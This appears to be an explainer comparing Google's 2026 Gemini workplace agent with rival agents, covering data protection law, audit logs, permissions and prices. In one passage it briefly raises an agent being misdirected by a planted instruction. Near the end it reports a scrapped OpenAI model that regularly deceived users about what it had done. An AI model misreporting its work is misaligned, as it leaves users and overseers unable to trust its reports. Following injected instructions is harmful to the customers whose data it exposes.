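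The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agentic system run its advertising campaigns. It also wants companies to have evidence of how their suppliers handle data, and not to rely on contracts alone. Both points concern advertising, but they rest on general data protection law, so a company whose agent handles email should expect the same treatment. Google's promise that its agent is secure would be a weak defence if the company had never checked what the agent could open.

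### What EU law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the same roles of controller and processor, because Britain's version is based on it. A British company that sells to customers in the EU has to follow both. The EU version is now stricter about automated decisions, because Britain relaxed its rule in 2025. The EU rule generally forbids leaving decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone entirely to software, unless that person has explicitly agreed, a contract makes it necessary or a law allows it.

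The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the EU's AI Act applies to agents even though it doesn't expressly mention them. Its strictest duties for companies that use AI apply to "high-risk" systems. An agent that orders shelves is very unlikely to count as one, but the same agent could if the company used it to sort job applications. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

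Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. For the Gemini agent, the provider is most likely Google. A company that builds its own agent is a provider itself. FlowHunt's *AI Agent Governance* describes disclosure more broadly than the Act does, as a duty of anyone who deploys a chatbot. The Act's disclosure rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

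An address at agents.company.com probably doesn't make it obvious enough that the sender is an AI, particularly on a phone that shows only the name "Anna". A sentence saying so at the top of the agent's first email would be much safer. Even if the legal duty is Google's, the company shouldn't remove that sentence to make the agent seem more human.

This duty probably doesn't apply when Maria uses the Gemini agent to draft an email, reads it and sends it herself, because the supplier is corresponding with Maria. If her assistant answers the supplier from her address without her reading anything, the supplier is dealing with an AI and has no way to tell. Britain has no general law that requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI, though its data protection rules require companies to be open about how they use people's information.

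Google may also be directly liable to people its software harms. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover a company's financial losses, such as overpaying for shelves.

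### Does a log that names the agent settle the matter?

Google's Agent Identity system, which FlowHunt reported became generally available in August, makes it easier to establish which agent did something, but the agent's name in a log doesn't identify who authorised the action.

Suppose the orders agent sends the dialysis patient's address and appointment times to another customer. The log states that the orders agent sent the email at 2:10 p.m. That entry would look the same in each of these cases:

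- An employee told the agent to send the information.
- An administrator had given the agent access to every customer's file, and it picked the wrong one.
- A stranger misdirected it with a planted instruction.
- A fault in Google's software mixed up two customers' sessions.

The company is responsible to the patient in all four cases, though how much it owes may depend on how well it had protected his data. The cause matters more for what happens next. The company might discipline the employee in the first case, but it would have to change its own permissions in the second. In the third, the ICO would want to know whether the company's security had been adequate. The company would have a strong claim against Google only in the fourth.

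To tell these cases apart, the company needs the log to trace the request, as it did for the wrong price, and to show who gave the agent access to the files and whether anyone approved the email. It may need this information quickly, because a controller must normally report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A recorded approval is weak proof of human control if Maria has stopped reading the emails she confirms. A company that relies on her approvals should therefore give her enough time to refuse.

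Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. A log that copies every email the agent reads will contain the patient's health information, and will keep it after the company has deleted the original. The company could avoid much of this by recording a reference to each email instead of its full text, but an investigator could then find that the email has been deleted. The company has to decide how long it needs the evidence, and delete both the log and the emails when that time is up.

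## How does it relate to Google's other Gemini agents?

Google had been releasing workplace AI products for almost two years before the Gemini agent, and it released agents for individuals over the same period. Many of these products have similar names. The table lists the main ones in the order they appeared.

| Product | First announced | For whom | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
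| Agentspace | December 2024 | Employees | Searches a company's data and gives access to agents | Absorbed into Gemini Enterprise |
| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Individuals | Uses websites on a person's behalf | Open to some US subscribers in April 2026 |
| Gemini Enterprise | October 2025 | Employees | Answers questions from company data and lets staff build or choose agents | On sale |
| "Gemini Agent" | November 2025 | Individuals | Handles email, schedules and web tasks | Unclear |
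| Agent Platform | April 2026, replacing Vertex AI | Developers | Builds, tests and runs agents | On sale |
| Workspace Intelligence | April 2026 | Workspace users and their agents | Connects related emails, chats and files | Gradual release from April 2026 |
| Gemini Spark | May 2026 | Individuals, and reportedly companies | Works on tasks in Workspace and on the web | In the Gemini iPhone app by September 2026 |
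| Gemini agent | October 2026 | Companies | Takes objectives and starts other agents | Private preview at launch; no announcement of a wider release found |

### From Agentspace to Gemini Enterprise

Agentspace let employees search many of their company's systems at once and use AI agents from the same place. Gemini Enterprise went on sale as its replacement in October 2025. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that Google had absorbed Agentspace into Gemini Enterprise, which makes the change sound more recent than it was.

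Google sold the new product in two versions. It aimed the cheaper one, Gemini Business, at small companies and single departments of large ones. Axios reported that Gemini Business cost $21 per person a month at launch. It had less storage than the full version and lacked some of its security and management features. The warehouse company would have paid $4,200 a month for its 200 employees to use Gemini Business, or $6,000 for the full version. The saving would not have been worthwhile if the company wanted agents to change its records, because that is when an administrator most needs the missing features.

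Employees on either plan used the same chatbot, according to Tech.co's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise AI Platform*. Gemini Enterprise also worked inside Microsoft 365 and apps from Salesforce and SAP a year before the new agent.

Employees still had to coordinate the agents themselves. For a report on the new warehouse, an employee might have asked the research agent about shelving prices and the data science agent about the budget, then combined the answers by hand. If the budget covered only half the shelves, the research agent would have kept pricing all of them until the employee told it to stop.

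### What Google added in April 2026

At its Next conference on 22 April, Google began using the name Gemini Enterprise for a family of products. *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) describes the Gemini Enterprise app as the place where employees find, create and run agents. Developers build agents on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex AI, which had given them access to Google's AI models since 2021. The platform also gained tools such as Agent Simulation, which tests an agent in realistic scenarios before anyone relies on it. Colleagues who can't program can use the developers' agents through the app.

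The biggest addition to the app was long-running agents. Gholami (2026), in *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force*, gave the example of financial reconciliation, which means checking that two sets of records agree. An agent could also start on a schedule, or when something happened in another application. The warehouse company could have had one compare its invoices with its deliveries every Friday night. On Monday, the app's Inbox would show the job under "Needs your input", "Errors" or "Completed". Gholami wrote that the new features would arrive over the following months, so customers couldn't necessarily do this straight away.

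Google announced Workspace Intelligence on the same day. According to Kim (2026) in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence*, it builds the knowledge graph that links a company's emails, chats and files, identifies which tasks matter most to a user at the moment, and learns how that person writes. Google described one of the features that came with it, Ask Gemini in Chat, with the line "Simply state your goal, and Gemini will work behind the scenes", which is much like Kurian's slogan about objectives six months later.

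In its summary of the conference's first day, Google Cloud (2026) also listed a "Workspace agent", which carries out multi-step tasks across Workspace without the user leaving Gemini Enterprise. By that description, Google already had an agent that could find the warehouse figures and put them into slides. The October agent does this from many more places, with one memory, and can also become a coworker with its own account.

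Companies can use client-side encryption to keep some files out of reach of all these agents. The company holds the keys to its files and can refuse access to any agent, and to Google itself, as Kim explained. An agent that can't decrypt a list of redundancies can't leak it, but it also can't check an encrypted quotation, so this protection suits files that no agent will need.

### From a gallery of agents to one that starts others

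In April, Google still expected companies to have many agents. Its Agent Gallery included agents made by Google, by a company's own staff, and by partners such as Oracle and ServiceNow. Employees could browse the partners' agents, request one and use it once IT approved it. According to a Google report cited by The Next Web, the average organisation ran 12 agents. Delahunty and Gerstenhaber were already offering tools to limit "sprawl" among thousands of agents.

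Having so many agents is a nuisance even when each one works well. Employees have to know which agent does what, and someone has to maintain all of them. Suppose the warehouse company moves the start of its financial year from January to April. If eight agents produce financial reports, someone has to correct the instructions for all eight, and may miss one. With a single agent that uses a shared skill for financial reports, they have only one set of instructions to correct.

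The Gemini agent also chooses which sub-agents to use. Developers could already organise agents into a network of sub-agents with the Agent Development Kit. The kit's new framework in April was "graph-based", which normally means that the developer charts the steps and the order they can follow, and so has to foresee most of what a job might involve. The Gemini agent starts sub-agents as it needs them, so if the warehouse is late for four unrelated reasons, it can assign a sub-agent to look into each one.

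What a company gives up is predictability. Google's Agent Designer, which needs no programming, lets staff combine a model's judgement with "deterministic" steps, which always give the same result for the same input. Gholami wrote that staff can inspect, test and approve every step before the workflow runs. A workflow for paying suppliers might look like this:

1. A model reads the supplier's name and the total from an invoice.
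2. A fixed rule compares the total with the original order.
3. If they differ by more than £50, the workflow stops and asks Maria.
4. The workflow sends the invoice for payment if the totals match closely enough or Maria has approved the difference.

The model may misread a total, but it can't skip Maria's check. An agent that plans its own steps might skip it, unless its permissions or Agent Gateway enforce the check.

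The fixed workflow is the better choice for 500 similar invoices a month. The Gemini agent is much better suited to a one-off question, such as why the warehouse is late, that doesn't justify mapping out a series of steps. Many companies will therefore want both, and "universal" describes what an employee can ask the agent to do more accurately than what a company should use it for.

### What happens to agents that companies have already built?

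Google doesn't appear to have said how the new agent relates to its existing ones. The existing agents will most likely keep working, because companies run them on a platform that Google still sells and was expanding in July 2026. Some also do important work. The Next Web reported that the Danish manufacturer Danfoss used Google's agents to automate 80% of the transactional decisions in its email orders, which cut response times from 42 hours to almost nothing. Danfoss would have little reason to hand those orders to a new general-purpose agent in private preview.

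Such companies would benefit if the Gemini agent could pass work to the agents they already have. Google created a standard for this, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers give each other tasks, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools and data. With A2A, one agent could request a list of late payments from the warehouse company's invoice agent without access to the accounts itself. According to The Next Web, 150 organisations were using A2A for real work in April. It is unclear whether the Gemini agent supports it.

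Some home-made agents are little more than a page of instructions and a few files. A company could turn these into skills for the Gemini agent, but it should check the permissions first. An old agent for progress reports may have had access to only one folder. If its instructions became a skill, they would guide an agent that can probably open everything its user can, so a badly worded instruction could bring in files that the old agent couldn't open.

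### Project Mariner and the consumer "Gemini Agent"

Project Mariner is an agent that works in a web browser. It looks at a page, then clicks and types much as a person would, so it can use websites that have no connector. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that it could shop, look things up, fill in forms and handle up to ten tasks at once on Google's servers. Only US subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan, could use it.

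The same article reported that Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites. Google published that score when it first showed Mariner in December 2024, so it is a poor guide to how well Google's agents used websites in 2026.

The Gemini agent generally reaches other systems through connectors, which request data directly instead of interpreting a screen. This is usually faster and more reliable. A browser would still be useful for a site without a connector, such as a local council's page about planning permission for the warehouse. It isn't clear whether Google gave the new agent Mariner's abilities.

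Google did say that its consumer feature "Gemini Agent", with a capital A, drew on what it had learned from Mariner. It released the feature in November 2025 alongside its Gemini 3 model. Like Mariner, the feature went first to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. It could use a person's Gmail and Calendar, and it asked for confirmation before important steps such as purchases.

The two products share a name, a family of models and the ability to handle email. The consumer feature was an assistant for one person, so it did not need company administrators, shared skills or coworker accounts. Whether the products share other technology is unknown.

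### Gemini Spark and the coding agents

Gemini Spark is more similar to the workplace agent. Google announced it in May 2026 at I/O, its developer conference. *Google Moving AI Agents into Mainstream Product Portfolio* (Waters, 2026) reports that Google's plans there for AI agents extended from Search and office software to smart glasses. Sood described Spark as a way to complete tasks across Workspace and the web, and said the October agent was therefore not an entirely new idea.

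Reports differ on who Spark is for. *Google's Agentic Gemini Era* (2026), a blog post by imisofts, a company that sells services to small businesses, called it a round-the-clock personal agent for Enterprise and Workspace customers. Sood, however, mentioned it for readers who couldn't use the new agent with their personal accounts, and the article's main picture shows Spark as an option in the Gemini app on an iPhone. Google probably offers it for both work and personal accounts.

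An agent that works around the clock almost certainly runs on Google's servers, as the Gemini agent does. The two probably also share a system for storing and resuming long jobs, since it would be odd for Google to build two. This is a guess based on how the products behave, because Google doesn't seem to have explained how much they share.

For an employer, the main difference is who controls the account. If Maria copies her suppliers' quotations into Spark on her personal account, the company can't limit what the agent does with them or see in its logs that she did it. A company that gives its staff the Gemini agent should tell them plainly which Gemini they may use for work.

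Google also has agents for programmers. At I/O it announced Antigravity 2.0, a new version of its software for writing programs with the help of agents. The Gemini agent writes code too, but often only as a step towards something else, such as a chart of the warehouse's spending. It overlaps more with the six data engineering and coding agents that Google announced in April for BigQuery, its data analysis service. One of these turned plain-language questions into programs and charts, which is close to what Google promised from the new agent's data skills.

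### Other names that are easy to confuse

"Gemini" isn't the only name that Google uses for several things, or that is easily mistaken for another:

- **Inbox.** The Inbox in Gemini Enterprise shows what a company's agents are doing. AI Inbox is a feature of Gmail that picks out a person's most important messages. A coworker agent's inbox is an ordinary mailbox, where people write to it.
- **Projects.** In Gemini Enterprise, a project is a shared workspace for people and agents. In Drive, it is a way to group files and emails on one subject.
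- **Studio and Designer.** Office workers can describe a simple routine in Workspace Studio, such as a reminder every Friday to update a spreadsheet. Agent Designer, in the Gemini Enterprise app, is for longer workflows. Agent Studio belongs to the Agent Platform and is mainly for technical teams.
- **Gemini Business.** This was the cheaper plan of October 2025. By April 2026, Google was advertising a "Gemini Enterprise Business Edition", which is probably the same plan under a new name.

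### Will there be a version for individuals?

Google plans a consumer version, according to InternetUA, but Pichai wants to deal with security, scale and performance at businesses first. Starting with businesses makes sense for security, because a company has administrators who can approve each connector and investigate strange emails. Home users have to do this themselves, and probably don't.

Offering the agent to all Gemini users could also be expensive. Gemini has more than a billion monthly users. If 1% of them gave the agent one 200-step job a week, at the illustrative cost of $20 a job used earlier, Google would spend $200 million a week, or more than $10 billion a year, and many of those users pay nothing. Businesses already pay for every employee who uses Gemini Enterprise, so they are the easier place to start for commercial reasons too.

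Pichai's explanation applies only to this agent, though. Google had released Mariner, the consumer Gemini Agent and Spark before it announced the workplace agent, so it wasn't holding agents back from consumers until businesses had tested them. Consumers may well get the new abilities through an update to Spark rather than as another product. Google doesn't seem to have given a date for a consumer version since October.

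## How does it compare with rival workplace agents?

By early December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all had agents that could do office work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI's were the easiest to get, since anyone with a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan could use them. Microsoft's were the most like Google's coworker agents because they could have their own mailboxes. Microsoft had described them months before Google announced its agents.

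Meta's Muse is a personal agent aimed at different work. The News International reported that it can shop, book travel, send emails and make payments. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

The table compares the four companies' agents as they stood in early December. "Autopilot" is Microsoft's word for an always-on agent with its own identity.

| | Gemini agent | OpenAI's dots | Microsoft's autopilots | Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Duet |
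|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | Selected companies at launch; no wider release found | People on most paid ChatGPT plans | Companies in a preview programme | Cowork is on general release; Duet is a research preview |
| **Unattended work** | Hours or days | Always on | Always on | Long tasks; Duet is persistent |
| **Own account and mailbox** | Coworker agents only | Own cloud computer; email address due "soon" | Yes, for agents that a team "hires" | Unclear |
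| **Outside apps** | Slack, Microsoft 365, Salesforce and others | More than 4,000 | Microsoft 365, plus whatever tools a developer adds | Workplace tools, through plugins |
| **Models** | Gemini and Claude, with others planned | OpenAI's | OpenAI's and Anthropic's in Copilot; the developer's choice in custom agents | Anthropic's |
| **Main controls** | Administrators approve permissions; a gateway checks traffic | The user approves logins and purchases | An administrator approves each type of agent; each agent has a human manager | Unclear for Duet |
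| **Price** | Reportedly part of Gemini Enterprise, $30 per person a month in 2025 | From $20 a month | Licences plus charges for use | Unclear for Duet |

The row on unattended work is the least useful for choosing between the agents. An always-on agent spends most of its time waiting for an email or a file change, so being always on doesn't mean it can finish a harder job than an agent that runs for two days.

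### OpenAI's dots and workspace agents

OpenAI released four overlapping products in just over five months. The first, workspace agents, came out on 22 April 2026, the same day Google announced long-running agents at its Next conference. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as shared agents that a team builds once and then uses in ChatGPT or Slack. They run in the cloud on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can prepare reports, write code and respond to messages within limits set by the organisation.

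ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. It is for longer tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation, and OpenAI lets the user follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions. It could make the slides about the new warehouse much as the Gemini agent would. Presence came on 22 July. OpenAI (2026) sells it to large companies for agents that answer questions, resolve issues and pass difficult cases on.

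Dots, announced on 29 September, are assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. An employee might ask ChatGPT Work to make the warehouse slides, but ask a dot to watch the construction schedule and report any delays. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and that people can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The figure of 4,000 apps comes from OpenAI's collection of plugins. It gives little indication of how much a dot can do in each app, which matters more to a company that uses only ten.

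Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer tried a dot before the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy, and helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Newton found it highly capable, though he had tested it only briefly. All of these tasks are jobs for a personal assistant. The main difference between the two kinds of agent is that a dot would work for one person, such as Maria in purchasing, and follow her preferences and instructions, while a coworker agent serves the whole team.

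OpenAI also has something closer to a coworker, specialist dots for organisations. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch page, has sections on these dots and on bringing them into Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. It is unclear whether a specialist dot gets a Microsoft mailbox this way.

On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available on the ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Until then, an individual had needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) noted that the free plan and the cheap Go plan still don't include a dot.

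*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) also reports that dots will "soon" get email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into a thread and have it find a meeting time that suits everyone. OpenAI is also working on dots that take notes during a meeting and start on the follow-up before the meeting ends. Emails from strangers will pose the same problem for a dot with an address as for a coworker agent, and an individual's dot may have no administrator to restrict who can write to it.

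### Microsoft's Copilot and its autopilots

Microsoft announced a new version of Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, on 25 September, two weeks before Google's event. The new version includes Home, for questions and longer tasks; Code, for building software; and Autopilot, which *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) described as an always-on agent that customers pay for by use.

Microsoft made Home generally available on 17 November and began releasing Autopilot the same day to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) explained that an employee using Home types a request into a single box, and software called Auto picks a model and how much effort to spend. If the job looks complicated, Auto may suggest moving it from Chat to Cowork, which handles longer tasks, and the employee can accept or refuse. Google promises that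 its own routing will work in much the same way.

Microsoft uses "autopilot" for more than the feature in Copilot. In June it launched Scout, a personal agent that people talk to in Teams, as the first of a category it called Autopilots. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*, reported that Scout stays active in the background and acts with its own identity. Companies can also build their own autopilots, which are the ones to compare with Google's coworker agents. It is unclear whether the Autopilot in Copilot also has a mailbox.

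The most useful description of a custom autopilot comes from someone who built one. Baeke (2026), in *Autopilots*, made an agent called DocHelper that reads documents people send it, summarises them and picks out key details. DocHelper has a mailbox, a Teams account, a manager and a place in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it in a comment on a Word document. Getting it to that point took four steps:

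1. **Build.** A developer writes the agent and uploads it to Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents. Microsoft's identity system creates a "blueprint", which records the permissions that every agent of this kind will ask for.
2. **Publish.** The developer submits the agent for approval. DocHelper, for example, asks for permission to read the mail it receives.
3. **Approve.** An administrator consents to the permissions and decides which employees may hire the agent.
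4. **Hire.** An employee finds the agent in Teams, gives it a name and address, and becomes its manager. The mailbox is ready a few minutes later.

The third step lets the agent use a type of tool but doesn't give it access to any team's files. The manager grants that access afterwards, as they would for a new colleague. The warehouse company could therefore approve one purchasing agent and let three sites each hire a copy. Each copy would have its own mailbox and access only to its own site's quotations. If the agent had a serious fault, an administrator could block all three copies at once through the blueprint. Google, too, requires companies to register every agent, but it isn't clear whether its coworker agents have a shared parent that an administrator can switch off.

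A tool called Copilot Studio offers an easier way to build an agent, with little programming. It wouldn't suit the shelving agent, because Baeke found that agents built this way work only with people inside the company, so one couldn't confirm an order with the supplier. They also can't open documents with protected sensitivity labels, and they have one memory for everyone they work with.

That shared memory could cause a leak like the one in Blanco's story about the confidential pay draft. Microsoft warns in its documentation that an agent with its own identity "might have access to content that not all participants" in a conversation may see. Google warned of this less plainly in its announcement.

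According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's user account has no password and nobody can sign in to it as they would to an ordinary account, so a fraudster can't trick the agent into revealing a password. But the account can join groups and inherit their permissions, including "dynamic" groups, which add members by rule. If the warehouse company has a dynamic group for everyone whose department is "Purchasing", and someone enters that department in the shelving agent's record, the agent could gain access to all the group's files without anyone deciding to share them.

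### Anthropic and the business software companies

Anthropic sells Claude Cowork for office tasks. i-SCOOP reported in *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker* that Claude Cowork became generally available in April 2026, and that Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with Anthropic and released it in June. i-SCOOP found both products strikingly similar to ChatGPT Work. All three break a large task into steps, connect to workplace tools and deliver a finished result.

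Anthropic released Claude Duet, a newer rival, as a research preview on 21 October, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), which groups Duet with dots and Muse as a persistent assistant. Like Muse, Duet had not reached European consumers by early December. It came out less than two weeks after Google's announcement, but it is unlikely to be a response because the two were almost certainly in development at the same time.

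Salesforce and ServiceNow also sell agents, which start from the records in each company's own software. A sales team that keeps its customer records in Salesforce may find that a Salesforce agent works best with them. The Gemini agent can reach both companies' systems through connectors, so a customer might use the same data through either Google's agent or the other company's.

### Was Google first to give an agent a mailbox?

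Microsoft had almost certainly done so first, though only in preview. The sequence is easy to get wrong because Microsoft released Agent 365 in stages:

- **18 November 2025.** Agent 365 reached Frontier customers with a register of agents and access controls, as Pupuweb's *MC1187782*, a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators, records. The notice doesn't mention mailboxes.
- **1 May 2026.** Agent 365 was due for general release, but only for agents that borrow an employee's permission. 365community.online's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ* warned that agents acting under their own identity would not be ready on equal terms.
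- **May 2026.** Microsoft was already describing an "AI teammate" for purchasing in its documentation. Employees email requests to the agent's mailbox, and it checks the finance systems and answers under its own name.
- **June 2026.** In Microsoft's list of uses for an agent's own identity was sending emails from its own mailbox.
- **8 October 2026.** Google announced coworker agents with their own addresses.
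- **27 October 2026.** Baeke published the account of building DocHelper, and autopilots were still a preview.

Google therefore described the idea at least five months after Microsoft. There is also evidence beyond Microsoft's documentation that the accounts existed. According to a technical note on a Microsoft project site, programmers could create agent user accounts while that part of the system was still in beta, and a new account's mailbox usually appeared within 10 to 15 minutes.

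Google and Microsoft may both have yet to make such mailboxes generally available. Microsoft's were in preview at the end of October, and no general release of Google's has been found.

It also depends on what counts as giving an agent a mailbox. Any company could have let a program log in to an ordinary email account years ago. Microsoft and Google have each added a type of account that their systems recognise as belonging to software, with its own rules. Google's visible contribution may be the separate @agents.company.com address.

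### Who has to say yes before the agent starts?

Microsoft requires an administrator to approve a custom autopilot before anyone can use it. Google also has administrators approve a coworker agent's permissions, according to Europa Press. OpenAI, by contrast, turned dots on by default for companies on ChatGPT Enterprise, so employees can use them without an administrator doing anything.

oaoage's *dots* (2026) reported that those companies can try dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, with billing starting the next day. That gives them six weeks from the announcement, including the end-of-year holidays. An administrator who isn't ready to supervise the agents would do better to turn them off now than to find out in February what they have done and how much they cost.

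OpenAI relies more on the individual user's approval. A dot can fill in a website login saved in a password manager, but only with permission, and in the United States it can make a purchase if the user approves it. This works well for one person buying one item, but it protects a company less well because the employee who approves an order may be spending from someone else's budget.

Keverenge also reported that a dot's profile lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished. This list is enough for Maria to manage her own dot, but an administrator with 200 employees needs all the lists in one place.

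Microsoft is trying to provide that for everyone's agents, including Google's. Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May and 17 November. Most of these are probably simple assistants without mailboxes, so the number is a poor guide to how many companies have digital coworkers. Microsoft also announced new identities in its system for agents built with other companies' tools, including those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Salesforce and ServiceNow. These identities were in preview, and Microsoft expected to finish adding them in December.

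The list's entry for Google is Vertex AI, the old name of its developer platform, which may not include the Gemini agent. Even if it did, a Microsoft identity would not automatically control what the agent does in Google's systems. If an administrator revoked that identity, the agent should lose access to the company's Microsoft files, but it might still send email from Workspace.

### Comparing the prices

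Microsoft sells Agent 365 separately or as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that lists at $99 per person a month, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026). For 200 employees, E7 costs $19,800 a month, compared with $6,000 for Gemini Enterprise at its 2025 price. However, the E7 price includes the office software, while Google customers pay for Workspace on top of Gemini Enterprise.

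A trial costs much less. Baeke's agents appeared only once the organisation had at least one E7 licence, and each hired agent needed a seat. Frontier customers get 25 seats free, so a company that already uses Microsoft 365 could try up to 25 autopilots for about $99 a month, plus the cost of running them.

It is less clear which licences agents will need after the preview ends. Licensing School says agents need none of their own, because Microsoft charges for the people who use or manage them. According to the note on Microsoft's project site, however, an agent's account needs a Microsoft 365 licence to have a mailbox. Both may be right if the first is about supervising agents and the second is about the email service. In that case, 50 agents with mailboxes would need 50 licences on top of those for staff, a worry Google's customers share.

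Usage-based charges could matter more than either. Microsoft bills for Autopilot this way, and from 2 November it was due to turn on usage-based billing by default for some services in its Copilot licences for small and medium-sized businesses, according to Millward's *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (2026). At the illustrative $20 a job used earlier, an agent that did one long job every night would cost about $600 a month. Google's reported flat price looks cheaper for a company with a few very busy agents, though Google may not keep it for such heavy use.

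An individual can use a dot with OpenAI's Plus plan, which costs $20 a month. OpenAI has temporarily raised how much a dot can do within each plan, so the allowance may shrink later. Work that a dot starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts against the plan's usual limits.

### Why Google sells a competitor's model

Google offers Anthropic's Claude inside the Gemini agent, though Anthropic also sells Cowork and Duet for much of the same work. Microsoft's Copilot similarly lets employees choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have their own office agents. Spataro wrote that "no single lab is the best at everything" to explain why Microsoft offers both.

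The arrangement makes sense for Google. A company that prefers Claude for legal documents but can't get it in the Gemini agent may move its lawyers to Claude Cowork, and Google would lose the connection to their files and email as well as the model fee. If Claude is one of the choices, Google keeps the customer and probably earns something from running the model in its own data centres. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it benefits somewhat when Anthropic does well.

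Anthropic reaches customers it might never have signed up by itself, but in return it lets Google control the relationship with them. Google's February 2027 rules for outside agents in Workspace presumably cover Cowork too, so Google would distribute Anthropic's product, compete with it, and decide what Anthropic's agents can do in Workspace.

For customers, the weak point is the router, because Google presumably keeps more of the money when its own model does the work. The router may still choose fairly, and a company could check by giving 50 of its own past jobs to each model and comparing the results with the router's choices.

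OpenAI's customers have no such choice, which could matter if a model turns out to be faulty. In September, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched instead on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned with what its users want. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but if a similar fault got through, a company using dots would have to wait for OpenAI to fix it. A company using Copilot or the Gemini agent could switch models the same afternoon it noticed the fault.

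### Is this a new kind of product?

Mahmoud Ramin of Info-Tech Research Group, a firm that advises companies' IT departments, thinks Google's launch doesn't create a new category, and the dates support this view. By 8 October, several companies had released cloud agents for long office tasks, Microsoft had described agents with mailboxes, and Copilot was already offering a choice of models from different companies. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) likewise presented the agent as Google's entry into a race among technology companies.

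Google's pitch is the combination of one agent with one memory, an office suite it already runs, and a choice of models. Microsoft can say nearly all of this about Copilot. It also runs an office suite, to which customers add 90 billion emails a week, according to Spataro. Its Work IQ, which picks out the information that matters for a task, does a similar job to Google's Workspace Intelligence.

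Google's claim to offer a single agent is stronger against OpenAI. An employee with a ChatGPT subscription who wants help with the warehouse has to choose among ChatGPT Work, a workspace agent and a dot, and may not know the difference. With the Gemini agent, the same employee makes one request, which is simpler, although Google has many other products with similar names.

Large companies are unlikely to settle on one supplier. i-SCOOP reported in July that 92% of the Fortune 500 used ChatGPT in some form, and Google says nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise. Even if all of the roughly 40 Fortune 500 companies without ChatGPT were in the top 100, about half of the Fortune 100 would still be using both.

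A smaller company will probably choose an agent that works with the office suite it already has. An agent with a mailbox needs an email system, and the warehouse company wouldn't move 200 people from Gmail to Outlook to get a better purchasing agent. If it used Microsoft 365, it could start a trial with an autopilot now, while a Google customer without a place in the preview would have to wait. In the meantime, the Google customer's staff could use dots or Claude with their Workspace files, and they may be reluctant to switch again once they have an assistant adapted to how they work.

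## How reliably can agents of this kind do office work?

In recent tests, the best AI models completed about half of a set of difficult office tasks and two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects. Nobody appears to have published such figures for the Gemini agent. Google doesn't seem to have released an independent test of how reliably it finishes long jobs across several applications, and no outside benchmark, hands-on review or customer report with measured results has turned up since October 2026. Early testers probably know a good deal about its faults, but until one of them publishes, the best evidence comes from tests of the models behind such agents.

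Google named Argon as the model for the agent's long jobs. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model. The gain came from fewer invented facts and better performance as an agent. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in the index, covering science and coding as well as office work, so a score of 53 doesn't mean Argon can do 53% of office jobs. Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 13 October that businesses and consumers could use the model. A company outside the agent's preview can therefore try Argon on its own work, though without the agent's memory and connectors.

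### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each agent got the freelancer's brief and files. People judged whether a reasonable client would find the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects.

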